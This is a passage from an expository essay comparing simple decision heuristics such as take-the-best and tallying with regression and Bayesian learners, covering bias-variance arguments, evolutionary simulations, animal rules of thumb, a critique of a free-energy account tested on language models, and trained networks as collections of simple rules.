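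In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer invented a climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, so they could calculate bias and variance exactly. Curves of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they could not take the right shape. Curves of degree 3 or higher had no bias, but their variance grew as the degree rose above 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true pattern.

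The same reasoning applies to decision rules. Tallying learns only the direction of each cue, and take-the-best also learns a ranking of the cues. Regression must estimate a weight for every cue and account for the overlap between cues, so an unlucky sample can distort it in more ways. Larger samples reduce variance but do not remove bias, so the advantage of a simple rule should shrink with experience. This happened in the networks that Binz and colleagues trained without a resource penalty.

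### Twenty real datasets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the idea in 1999 on 20 real data sets. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes the sets, which included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, mortality in American cities and drop-out rates in Chicago schools. Each set had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. One task was to judge which of two American cities had the higher homelessness rate, from cues such as rent control, unemployment and the share of vacant homes.

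The researchers randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times. Each time, every method learned what it needed from one half and then compared pairs of objects from the other. Besides take-the-best, tallying and regression, the test included minimalist, a heuristic that works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, list the results on the unseen half, along with those for naive Bayes, which combines all the cues as if each were independent evidence.

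| Method | Correct with yes-or-no cues | Correct with numerical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65% | |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | |

Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, while regression and tallying used all the available cues, an average of 7.7. With yes-or-no cues, regression had the best fit on the half of the data it learned from but was less accurate than both heuristics on the other half. Gigerenzer and Brighton had expected take-the-best's simplicity to reduce its accuracy slightly. The experienced decision theorists they asked usually guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

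The right-hand column weakens the claim somewhat. The researchers had made most of the yes-or-no cues by splitting numbers at the median. When regression was given the original numbers, it gained eight points, and take-the-best then only matched it. Naive Bayes also beat take-the-best on yes-or-no cues while using all of them (see the third view). The averages over the 20 datasets are stronger evidence that one cue can do as well as many than that it does better.

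Regression is also easy to beat when data are scarce, so in 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones. Each method had to compare the populations of German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat the other four when the methods learned from at most 40 per cent of the cities, but lost when they learned from more. Henry Brighton reanalysed the results in 2006 and found that Chater's group had tested the methods on all the cities, including those they had learned from, which favours a method that memorises. When the methods were tested only on unseen cities, take-the-best came first at every sample size. Brighton and Gigerenzer show similar results for house prices, the number of species on Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals, although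 take-the-best did not lead at every sample size in every data set.

These tests come largely from the group that proposed the heuristic and use datasets that are tiny by machine learning standards. They support a claim about learning from dozens or hundreds of cases, which is common for people and animals but not for large neural networks.

One comparison isolates the cause by changing only how take-the-best calculates cue validity. Take-the-best measures the validity of each cue separately. A "greedy" version first picks the most valid cue, then recalculates the validities of the others using only the pairs that cue left undecided, and so on down the list. This accounts for overlap between cues, and Schmitt and Martignon proved that it fits known cases better. On new cities, however, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the decision trees and the other complex methods. Each recalculation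 uses fewer pairs than the one before, so the later validities are less and less reliable.

Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test in which a computer searched all the orders of the nine city cues for the one that made the fewest mistakes on half of the cities. On the other half, this order made more mistakes than ranking the cues by validity. The search, which is hard in theory, produced a worse rule here, so evolution and learning may lose nothing by skipping it.

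### What it means for a rule to fit

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a simple rule can fit an environment that isn't simple. The cues to the size of German cities overlap in complicated ways, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54, and take-the-best succeeds by ignoring these correlations. A small sample gives poor estimates of them, and using poor estimates can lead to worse predictions than ignoring the correlations altogether.

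Non-compensatory weights, which make take-the-best agree with the weighted sum, do not explain the results either, because Gigerenzer and colleagues found them in only four of the 20 datasets.

Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed two artificial environments. In one, the cues were independent of each other and their validities fell off steeply, as in the non-compensatory case. In the other, every cue was always right when it distinguished two options, but some cues distinguished options more often than others. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, but it performed worse than its greedy version in the first and better in the second. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both. A rule that is capable of giving all the right answers can therefore still perform worse than another rule learned from the same cases.

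Tallying tends to beat regression when the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues overlap. Take-the-best tends to beat tallying when cues are scarce. Because *M* yes-or-no cues can distinguish at most 2^*M* objects, *N* objects need at least log₂ *N* cues to each have a distinct profile; eight objects, for instance, need three. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage counted through the possible environments with fewer than 1,000 objects and found that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most of those where *M* is no larger than log₂ *N*. But they also proved that tallying makes no mistakes if an environment contains every possible cue that is better than nothing but sometimes wrong, because the cues' errors cancel out.

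People can learn from feedback which strategy suits their environment. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had participants act as bank consultants and judge, from six cues, which of two companies was more creditworthy. After 24 pairs without feedback, participants were told only whether each choice was right or wrong. The right answer agreed with take-the-best about 90 per cent of the time for one group, and with a weighted sum equally often for another. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

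In finance, even ten years of data may be too little for a complex method to outperform a simple one consistently. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments, but divided his own retirement savings equally among the funds available. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues later compared equal division with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each optimising method estimated its parameters from ten years of stock data, while equal division used no data. None of the optimising methods consistently earned better returns than equal division.

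The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that this success extends to opponents who respond to what an agent does: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that opponents make the world less predictable, and that simple rules do well when the world is hard to predict. The standard solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy is the best choice only against opponents who play theirs too, and people in one-off games rarely do. A player can instead treat the opponent's choice as random and pick the action with the highest average payoff. The reply is reasonable for a single encounter with a stranger, but weaker for repeated encounters, where an opponent can learn a simple rule and exploit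 it.

### Artificial evolution without a penalty for complexity

In all of these contests, researchers wrote the rules first and then measured how well the rules performed. A selection process would benefit from finding such rules, but it won't necessarily find them. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) instead let simulated agents evolve and then examined how the survivors made decisions.

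Each agent received a stream of signals from one of two sources, S or N, and had to identify the source. Each signal was a pair of binary digits. S sent 01 most often and N sent 10 most often, while both were equally likely to send 00 or 11. In the easiest environment, each digit took its typical value 90 per cent of the time, so S sent 01 in 81 per cent of cases and 10 in 1 per cent. In the hardest, each digit did so 60 per cent of the time, so S sent 01 in 36 per cent of cases and 10 in 16 per cent. Every trial began with random digits, and the typical values became one percentage point more frequent with each step until they reached the environment's target.

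If the two sources are equally likely, a single informative signal at full strength points to the right one 81 times out of 82 (99 per cent) in the easiest environment, so a good agent can simply copy the latest informative signal to its output. In the hardest environment, one such signal is right only 36 times out of 52 (69 per cent), so the agent should keep count of the signals for each source and decide when the lead passes a threshold. Psychologists call this strategy sequential sampling. A lead of *k* signals for one source gives odds of (36/16)^*k* in its favour, so a lead of four gives about 26 to 1, or 96 per cent.

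The agents had "Markov brains", each with 16 nodes that could be on or off. Two nodes received the signal, two gave the answer, and twelve were free for memory and processing. Logic gates connected them. A gate reads the state of some nodes and sets others according to a small table. A string of between 2,000 and 200,000 symbols, the agent's genome, specified the gates, and a copying error could add a connection, remove one or change a table. Evolution ran as follows:

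1. A population started with 100 variants of a random brain, with an average of 25 to 30 connections.
2. Each agent made 100 decisions. It scored one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for failing to answer within 100 signals.
3. Agents left offspring in proportion to their scores.
4. The offspring inherited the genome with random copying errors, and the cycle repeated for 10,000 generations.

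Kvam and colleagues ran 100 populations in each of 63 conditions, which combined seven levels of difficulty with nine waiting periods of 10 to 50 steps. The agent could not answer during the waiting period. The score did not directly reward or penalise brain size.

Brains shrank in every environment for the first 200 to 400 generations, and then their sizes diverged. With a waiting period of 40 steps, agents in easy environments ended with about 15 to 20 connections, fewer than they started with. Agents in medium environments had 25 to 30, and those in hard environments had nearly 35 and were still adding connections. Most populations became almost perfect at the task. The main exceptions were those with difficult signals and short waiting periods, where an example population reached only 82 per cent.

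To find out what information the agents used, Kvam and colleagues correlated the agents' final answers with the signals at each earlier step. In easy environments the answers depended mainly on the last few signals, which resembles a one-reason heuristic. In hard environments they depended on a longer history and weighted it more evenly, as sequential sampling would. These correlations and the count of connections are indirect evidence of the procedure the brains used, so they only support calling it "heuristic-like".

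The brains shrank even though the score did not penalise complexity. Kvam and colleagues suspect that copying errors were responsible. An error is more likely to damage an agent's decisions if many connections contribute to them, so small brains pass on their abilities more reliably. Another possible explanation is that an easy task needs few connections, so errors that remove the spare ones do no harm and accumulate. The experimenters did not vary the error rate, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations. If the first explanation is right, evolution itself penalises complexity. This penalty works much like the description-length penalty in the first view, under which a connection takes fewer bits to record if its exact value does not matter.

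The experiment supports the second view's conclusion, because the environment determined how simple the evolved procedures were. It does not support the bias-variance argument that noise favours simple rules, because the noisier environments produced larger brains. The two findings are compatible, because bias and variance matter when a rule is learned from few, noisy cases. Each population made 100 million decisions as it evolved, so it had plenty of cases to learn from. The noise in the experiment affected the evidence for each single decision, and an agent can average that out by counting more signals.

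Kvam and colleagues point out that their results contradict the idea that heuristics are used when a choice is especially difficult. They also doubt that the results support the view that organisms mainly use heuristics. The agents had only twelve free nodes, so they could hardly have evolved anything elaborate, and larger brains might behave differently.

### Rules of thumb in animals

Living animals have an advantage over simulations and datasets because biologists can study a rule in the environment where it evolved. Some ants, for example, judge a nest's area by how often they cross their own trails. This measure is reliable because their paths cover the floor fairly evenly.

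Foraging shows even better how a rule depends on its environment. An animal feeding on a patch of food has to decide when to move on. Yoh Iwasa and colleagues worked out the best rules for this in 1981, as Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe. If all patches start with similar amounts, each item found means that less remains, so the animal should become readier to leave. If some patches are rich and others nearly empty, a find is evidence that this patch is rich, so the animal should become more inclined to stay. If the items are scattered entirely at random, finding one gives the animal no information about what is left, and the best possible policy is itself a heuristic, which is to spend a fixed time on each patch.

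The wasp *Venturia canescens*, which lays its eggs in caterpillars, has a rule of the first sort. The scent of its hosts sets how long it tends to stay, and each host it finds shortens the visit. Related species differ in whether finding a host makes them stay longer or leave sooner. Biologists do not yet know enough about most of these species' environments to tell whether Iwasa's theory explains the differences.

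A rule of thumb can also explain details that a theory of the best outcome leaves open. The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest from six-sided cells. In nests of up to 15 cells, researchers have seen only 18 arrangements, although 155 would use equally little material. István Karsai and Zsolt Pénzes proposed that the wasp adds each new cell where the combined age of the existing walls is greatest, which it could judge by scent. This rule accounts for all but one of the observed arrangements, and a small error in following it would explain the exception.

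Hutchinson and Gigerenzer are cautious about how much such cases prove. A rule may work well in an environment without having evolved for it, and it may have survived for some other reason. Most of the good examples come from social insects, perhaps because their nervous systems are small, or because biologists find it easier to think of insects as following rules than to think of larger animals that way. One specialist in social insects suggested to them that further research would replace many of these rules with more complicated mechanisms. Other animals devote remarkable resources to a single important task. For example, birds that store food remember many hiding places, and pigeons navigate by a surprising variety of methods.

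### The effort of learning a cue order

The main objection to take-the-best is that it seems simple only because the work of ranking the cues beforehand isn't counted. Juslin and Persson (2002), in *PROBabilities from EXemplars (PROBEX)*, proposed a rival model that doesn't need this preparation. It stores individual cases and judges a new one by those that resemble it. The version that best matched people's answers retrieved only two cases. Juslin and Persson also calculated that ranking the cues in the German cities problem would take 30,627 comparisons, because nine cues must be checked on each of 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 pairs of cities.

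Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas added in 2008 that human memory may not be able to do this. A blog post on the dispute, *2008 Psych Review* (2009), sets out their case. People would have to track how often each cue occurs with each outcome, and several experiments contradict the idea that they do this automatically. They would also have to notice when a cue is absent, which is harder than noticing when one is present. Cues may also come to mind in some other order, such as most recently used first.

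Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008), in *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition*, reply that only a few heuristics need an order of cues, and that a person need not work it out alone because evolution can supply it or other people can teach it. They add that if memory could not provide the information needed to calculate validities, most theories of how people learn about cues would fail too. They also say that people follow a subjective ranking of cues, which may differ from the true one. Dougherty and colleagues objected that this makes take-the-best vague. The objection has some merit, because a theory that allows any order predicts much less than one that specifies it.

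If evolution or teaching supplies the order, the effort goes into the selecting process and the learned procedure remains simple. The objection still matters for rules that a person has to learn from experience, because the same brain then has to do both the learning and the deciding.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues measured how much experience the methods need. They returned to 19 of the 20 datasets and let each method learn from between two and ten objects, repeating every test 5,000 times. Tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, but take-the-best with numerical cues was the most accurate method with three or more. With seven objects it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent after learning from half of the dataset. Seven cities and nine cues require 21 × 9 = 189 comparisons, by the same calculation that gave 30,627 earlier.

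Such small samples usually produced a poor cue order, but this did little harm. The correlation between the quality of the order and the accuracy of take-the-best's predictions never exceeded 0.2. The direction of the cues mattered far more, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.7 for samples of two objects. Directions are also much easier to learn. Two objects gave the right direction for a cue about 60 per cent of the time, and ten objects about 80 per cent. The order still made some difference, since minimalist, which uses the same directions but a random order, did clearly worse.

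People may know the directions of many cues without any data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students in Berlin about the directions of 51 cues from ten of the datasets, for example whether cities with more unemployment have more or less homelessness. The students were right 67 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran the heuristics using the students' answers instead of real data. In the majority version, each cue takes the direction that most students chose, and take-the-best ranks the cues by how strongly the students agreed.

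| Heuristic and source of its knowledge | Seven intuitive datasets | Three counterintuitive datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, half of the real data | 68% | 68% |
| Take-the-best, individual students | 65% | 42% |
| Take-the-best, majority of students | 68% | 42% |
| Tallying, half of the real data | 66% | 69% |
| Tallying, majority of students | 68% | 41% |

On seven datasets, using the majority's opinions worked as well as using data on half the objects. On the other three, which concerned highway accidents, fuel consumption and the sleep of mammals, the heuristics did worse than a coin toss. For instance, most students assumed that lower speed limits go with fewer accidents, but in these data the roads with lower limits had more. Katsikopoulos and colleagues divided the datasets into intuitive and counterintuitive ones only after seeing the answers, so the division doesn't help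 predict when to trust intuition. But the experiment does counter the claim that take-the-best needs tens of thousands of comparisons, because the heuristic needs roughly correct cue directions, which common sense often provides.

### The abilities beneath a heuristic

Even a rule that is easy to learn may depend on complex processes. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer seem to concede part of the objection when they say that complex abilities allow heuristics to be simple. For example, infants begin to track objects against a cluttered background at two or three months, yet programmers found the same task extremely hard. The theory of heuristics relies on such abilities without explaining them.

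The recognition heuristic shows how much a simple rule can gain from the ability to recognise names. When someone has heard of only one of two cities, the rule is to choose that city as the larger. Suppose this is right 80 per cent of the time, while a person who has heard of both cities chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises all of 100 cities scores 60 per cent. Someone who recognises 50 can use the heuristic on about half of the pairs, relies on knowledge for a quarter and guesses on the remaining quarter, for a total of about 68 per cent. This less-is-more effect arises because people tend to hear more about large cities, so not having heard of a city is evidence that it is smaller. The effect is unrelated to variance. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report a real case in which Americans judged the sizes of German cities better than those of American ones, because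 they often recognised both American cities and so could not use the heuristic.

The recognition heuristic takes one line to state, but it would be useless without a memory that can tell familiar names from new ones. The critics are therefore right that a simple rule does not show that the agent as a whole is simple. For a process that selects rules, though, what matters is how much a rule adds to what the agent already has. The recognition heuristic adds almost nothing, because recognition memory serves many other purposes. Take-the-best needs a ranking of cues, and a ranking for comparing cities has few other uses, so the effort of learning it should be counted as part of the heuristic. The critics' point is therefore a problem for heuristics like take-the-best, but not for those that rely on abilities the agent already has.

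It also raises the harder question of why the brain would use simple rules to choose between options, which Hutchinson and Gigerenzer address. Some human abilities seem to involve very demanding calculations. The control of movement, for example, appears to combine uncertain information in the way Bayesian inference prescribes, so the brain could presumably have evolved equally sophisticated ways of choosing. They answer that simple rules need less information from the outside world and, above all, predict new cases well. Complex abilities explain how a simple rule can work, but the main reason to prefer it to a complex one is its accuracy.

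Whether a rule is simple also depends on how the agent using it is built. A person who consciously multiplies cues by weights and adds them up works much harder than one who just counts the cues (tallying). But evolution can build the weights into an insect's senses by making the receptors for important cues more sensitive, so that its nervous system only has to add up the signals. A weighted sum is then as easy for the insect to use as tallying, and tallying would be the better rule only if it predicted more accurately.

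## Third view: the best learner weighs everything, and simple rules are a limiting case

Most of the studies behind the second view compared heuristics with ordinary regression or a few other methods. A heuristic that beats a method that uses information badly might still lose to one that uses the same information well. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that it always will. If they are right, a selection process that rewards only accuracy and can reach any procedure should end with a graded weighting of all the cues, not with take-the-best or tallying.

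An agent with an extra piece of information can still choose as it would have done without it, so the information cannot hurt if the agent interprets it correctly. Suppose the best cue gives option A a 70 per cent chance of being better than option B. In five cases out of eight, a second cue raises that chance to 85 per cent, and in the other three it lowers it to 45 per cent. An agent that ignores the second cue is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that switches to B in the three unfavourable cases is right almost 74 per cent of the time. If the second cue never lowered A's chance below 50 per cent, the agent would always choose A and do as well as before.

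But a learner with few data doesn't know that the figure is 45 per cent. Ordinary regression goes wrong because it fits small samples as if they were representative. Parpart and colleagues propose giving the sample less weight rather than discarding part of it.

### From regression to tallying

Statisticians already have a method for giving a small sample less weight, called ridge regression. Code each cue as +1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it does not tell them apart, and code the outcome as +1 or −1 in the same way. Ridge regression then finds the weights *w* that minimise

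‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *θ*‖*w*‖²,

where *y* lists the outcomes and *X* is a table of cue values with one row per comparison. The first term is the total squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty *θ*. With *θ* at zero this is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* pulls the weights towards zero, so accidents in the sample move them less.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior, a belief about the weights that the learner holds before seeing any data. Suppose the learner expects each weight to come from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *η*, and the noise in the outcomes has variance *σ*². The most probable weights given the data are then the ridge weights with *θ* = *σ*²/*η*². A narrow bell curve is a strong prior because it takes a lot of data to move the estimates away from zero.

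Ridge regression alone does not lead to tallying. As the penalty grows, all the weights shrink, but a cue that did better in the sample still gets a larger weight than one that did worse. Parpart and colleagues therefore add an assumption, also found in an early version of tallying, that the learner knows the direction of every cue in advance. They cut off the half of each weight's bell-curve prior that has the wrong sign and call the result the half-ridge model.

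For cues that do not overlap, the calculation is simple. Let *n* be the number of comparisons in which a cue favours one of the options, and *d* the number it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. Before the cut, the learner's updated belief about that cue's weight is a bell curve with

mean = *η*²*d* / (*η*²*n* + *σ*²) and standard deviation = *ησ* / √(*η*²*n* + *σ*²).

As *η* approaches zero, the mean shrinks in proportion to *η*², but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to *η*, so the curve ends up centred on zero relative to its width, whatever the data were. Cutting off the negative half leaves half a bell curve, whose average is *η*√(2/π), or about 0.8*η*, for every cue. Choices depend only on the ratios between weights, so equal weights amount to tallying, however small they are. Parpart and colleagues prove that the result also holds when cues overlap.

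For example, take ten comparisons in which one cue is right nine times and another six times, with no overlap between them and a noise variance of 1. The half-ridge model gives these average weights:

| Width of the prior, *η* | Better cue | Worse cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.00827 | 0.00805 | 1.03 |

The weights become exactly equal only if the prior is infinitely strong, so that no amount of data could make them differ. But the learner's choices can match tallying with a much weaker prior. If the weights of a handful of cues differ by only 3 per cent, the weighted sum leads to a different choice from tallying only when the counts are tied and tallying has to guess.

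Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because they act like strong priors that suit the real environment. But taken literally, the limiting prior is a belief that every cue is almost worthless compared with the noise, which is false wherever cues predict well. Only its treatment of the cues as about equally useful can fit a real environment.

The result does not depend on the bell curve. The lasso, a method that penalises the sizes of the weights instead of their squares, also turns into tallying when the penalty is very strong and the directions of the cues are known. This may be surprising because the lasso usually sets many weights to exactly zero, so one might expect a very strong version to keep only a single cue, as take-the-best does.

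### The corresponding result for take-the-best

Take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues but not the differences in their validity, so it needs another model. Parpart and colleagues make one copy of the outcome for each cue and run a separate regression on each copy, using all the cues. In the first cue's copy, the weight of the first cue is free, while the prior pulls the weights of the others towards zero. Without a prior, every copy gives the same prediction as ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each copy uses only its own cue, with the weight

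*w* = 2*v* − 1,

where *v* is the cue's validity. A cue with a validity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a validity of 0.6 gets 0.2.

The model then follows whichever copy makes the largest prediction in either direction. With an infinitely strong prior, that copy belongs to the most valid cue that distinguishes the options, so the model makes the same choice as take-the-best. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, it becomes the version of tallying that learns cue directions from the sample.

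This equivalence is weaker than the one for tallying. The prior removes the information about overlap between cues, but one cue decides alone only because Parpart and colleagues give the model a decision rule that uses a single cue. They acknowledge that the model misdescribes the problem, since it treats a single outcome as several. So take-the-best is the limit of a family of models, but the proof gives no reason to think a learner with sensible beliefs would belong to that family.

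### Twenty datasets and 21 priors

Parpart and colleagues tested the half-ridge model on the 20 datasets of the original contest, using 21 prior strengths. They trained the model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and tested it on the remaining ones, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. The model predicted most accurately with a prior of intermediate strength in all 20 datasets, at every sample size they tried.

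Tallying did worse than regression in this test, the opposite of the earlier result. The researchers had given every version of the model the correct cue directions, so regression could no longer get them wrong. When they used the second model, which learns the directions from the sample, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets after 10 or 20 pairs, and take-the-best beat regression in 18. This fits the finding of Katsikopoulos and colleagues that cue directions matter far more than cue order. Much of tallying's advantage over regression seems to come from getting fewer directions wrong. Intermediate priors again did better than either extreme, though for the take-the-best version the appendix reports this only as the usual result.

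Regression can overtake take-the-best when there is more data to learn from. One of the datasets has 22 houses, which form 231 pairs, and ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and the current taxes. After learning from 20 pairs, take-the-best was better than ordinary regression at predicting which house sold for more, but after 100 pairs regression was better. The bias-variance argument predicts this reversal. Parpart and colleagues found that a learner with a suitable prior doesn't need to switch from a heuristic to regression as data accumulate, because the best strength for the prior was about the same at all three sample sizes.

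However, they compared the priors by their accuracy on the test pairs. A real learner has to choose a prior before it knows how well that prior will do, and ten comparisons give it little evidence for choosing one. The half-ridge model also took its cue directions from the whole dataset, including the test pairs. The simulations therefore show that each dataset has a better prior than the heuristic's, but not that a learner could find it.

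Another possible problem is that the same house could appear in both a training pair and a test pair, which resembles the flaw Brighton found in an earlier comparison. Parpart and colleagues checked this by sampling objects instead of pairs. Every model's accuracy fell by a few percentage points, and those closest to ordinary regression fell the most, but intermediate priors still performed best.

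### A correct prior and free computation

Gigerenzer and Brighton claimed that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no effort to use. This can be true when data are scarce and the alternative is regression without a prior, but it is false when the alternative is a learner with the correct prior. Defenders of heuristics can give up this claim and keep most of their case, which concerns agents that have to learn from a few examples in a world they do not fully understand, with no guarantee that their prior is correct.

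A wrong prior can cause errors that more data cannot correct. A half-ridge learner that started with the Berlin students' mistaken belief about speed limits and accidents could shrink that cue's weight towards zero but never reverse its direction, however many roads it was trained on. Tallying with the same directions has the same limitation.

The argument also leaves out how much computation each method needs. Parpart and colleagues work at what psychologists call the computational level, meaning they ask which answer is best, regardless of how anyone could find it. Tallying only requires counting. When cues overlap, a half-ridge learner has to average over all the combinations of weights with the right signs, usually without a simple formula for the result, and some of the datasets have as many as 18 cues.

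Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can do something equivalent to the better models. If it can, people who seem to use a heuristic may be using a more elaborate procedure that usually gives the same answers. Otherwise, heuristics may approximate the better models with less computation, as the first view holds.

A selection process such as evolution tests its results over many generations, so it could adjust the strength of a prior even though no individual animal could work out the right strength from ten comparisons. On the third view, a heuristic can't be the most accurate outcome, so selection for accuracy alone should settle on an intermediate strength. If computation were also penalised, selection might go all the way to the heuristic wherever the loss of accuracy was small.

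### Whether people use heuristics

If people weigh everything they can, this should be clearest when information is free and on display. Experiments mostly support this. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, participants could look up six cues before each choice at no cost, and on average they looked up 4.7. A weighted sum predicted 80 per cent of their choices and take-the-best predicted 71 per cent. Both figures are high because the two rules usually agree. On the 39 per cent of trials where they disagreed, the weighted sum predicted 60 per cent of choices and take-the-best 40 per cent. Several weak cues could also outweigh a strong one in this task, which may be another reason people looked up so many.

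Heuristics are more common when information is costly or must be recalled, as in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment on memory load. Defenders of take-the-best can note that they originally proposed it for decisions from memory. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* gives the example of someone who recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not, and judges Milan to be larger without recalling any other fact.

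But people deciding from memory do not always stop so early. Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, report that most people take account of conspicuous cues even when they predict poorly. Someone using take-the-best would reach such cues last, if at all. The result supports Dougherty and colleagues' suspicion that cues may not come to mind in order of validity.

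The theory of heuristics can accommodate both sets of results. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* explains that, under this theory, people select a strategy that suits the situation, so they may weigh cues in one experiment and stop at the first in another. But a learner whose prior varies in strength could produce the same pattern. Classifying people by the rule that best predicts their choices will not distinguish the two explanations, because a split of 60 to 40 could come from people switching between two rules or using one intermediate weighting throughout. The Marburg experiments with aliens share this limitation because Binz and colleagues inferred the rule from choices, though to a lesser degree because they compared several models.

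Records of what people look up are better evidence. Take-the-best would rarely require looking up 4.7 cues out of six. These records are not conclusive, because people can look at a cue out of curiosity and then ignore it.

### An attempt at reconciliation

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that an agent should stop early if it is unsure how far to trust its own evidence. The argument uses active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which agents choose what to do by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. Bogdan's agent is uncertain about two things: which option is better, and how reliable its prior and its cues are. The value of looking at one more cue is

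information gained about the options − information gained about reliability.

The agent stops when the second term exceeds the first. Bogdan argues that an agent very uncertain about reliability stops after a limited number of cues, and that heuristics are then the optimal policy even if computation carries no penalty.

The subtraction is hard to justify, because an agent that wants to choose correctly has no reason to avoid learning how reliable its evidence is. Bogdan concedes that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility (the average value of its outcomes) instead of minimising expected free energy. The argument therefore does not count against Parpart and colleagues' claim, which is about accuracy. A learner that doubts its cues can shrink their weights, as the half-ridge model does, and still look at all of them.

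The proof has two problems. Bogdan's general formula for expected free energy counts both kinds of learning as costs, but the proof treats learning about the options as a benefit without explaining the change of sign. The proof also requires that the cost of each further cue never fall, but the lemma it cites establishes only that the cost is never negative. The cost does fall, because for large numbers of cues the total in Bogdan's formula grows like half the logarithm of the number of cues, so the *k*th cue costs only about 1/(2*k*). Since the benefit of each cue also declines, the proof does not guarantee that cost overtakes benefit.

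Bogdan's simulations rarely produced decisions based on one reason. For the same listed level of uncertainty, one table gives a best stopping point of 22 cues and another gives 9, both far more than one. In a simpler model with yes-or-no cues, the agent stopped after exactly one cue in just 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

A further theorem states that the agent makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best when the cues' weights, log(*v*/(1 − *v*)), are non-compensatory, meaning that each weight is greater than the sum of the smaller ones. For instance, validities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 give weights of 2.94, 1.10, 0.41 and 0.20, and the last three add up to only 1.71. But with such weights, a full weighted sum already agrees with take-the-best. The first cue determines the choice whether the agent looks at one cue or all four, so the agreement doesn't depend on uncertainty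 about reliability.

Bogdan also tested the idea on seven language models, treating each step of a model's written reasoning as a cue. He predicted that longer reasoning would make answers worse on questions that nobody can settle. Each model answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit, for a total of 7,875 answers. Bogdan defined the correct answer as "cannot be determined" for 31 of the questions, mostly forecasts of unprecedented events. The other 14 were arithmetic and probability problems.

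On the 31 unsettled questions, the models scored 77.1 per cent when they answered directly and between 62 and 67 per cent when they reasoned first. On the other 14, reasoning lowered the score by 1.7 points. The main analysis, which Bogdan registered before collecting the data, estimated that reasoning lowered the score on unsettled questions by 17.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 25.5.

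The effect was clear only in the three Qwen2.5 models. Results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in the same direction but inconclusive, Mistral 7B showed no clear effect, and Phi-3.5 did better with reasoning. None of the seven models was trained to reason at length. In a second registered analysis, which allowed the effect of reasoning to differ between questions, the probability of the predicted effect was 93.5 per cent, just below the 95 per cent threshold Bogdan had set for the main analysis.

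The experiment measures how often a model declines to answer. Answering "yes" to a forecast about 2030 may be a reasonable guess, but it scores nothing. Declining was never correct on the 14 comparison questions, so the results cannot distinguish worse judgement from a greater willingness to answer.

One of Bogdan's sample questions has a definite answer, although Bogdan treats "cannot be determined" as the right response. The question defines a type of sequence in which each term *a*ₖ₊₁ is at most *a*ₖ(1 + 1/*k*), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … belongs to it. It does, because the terms grow by factors of 3/2, 10/9 and 21/20, and the rule allows factors of up to 2, 3/2 and 4/3. A model that reasoned correctly would therefore be marked wrong. The experiment also did not record which considerations the models relied on, or in what order, so it provides no evidence that they use anything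 like take-the-best or would do better if they did.

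## Fourth view: trained networks are large collections of simple rules

A network's answers alone rarely show which rule produced them, but researchers can trace the computation inside a trained network. Some who have done this conclude that the network performs a task using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. The bag contains hundreds or thousands of rules, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and makes the answers that fit that pattern more likely. Each rule is simple and would often be wrong by itself, and the network is complex because it has so many of them.

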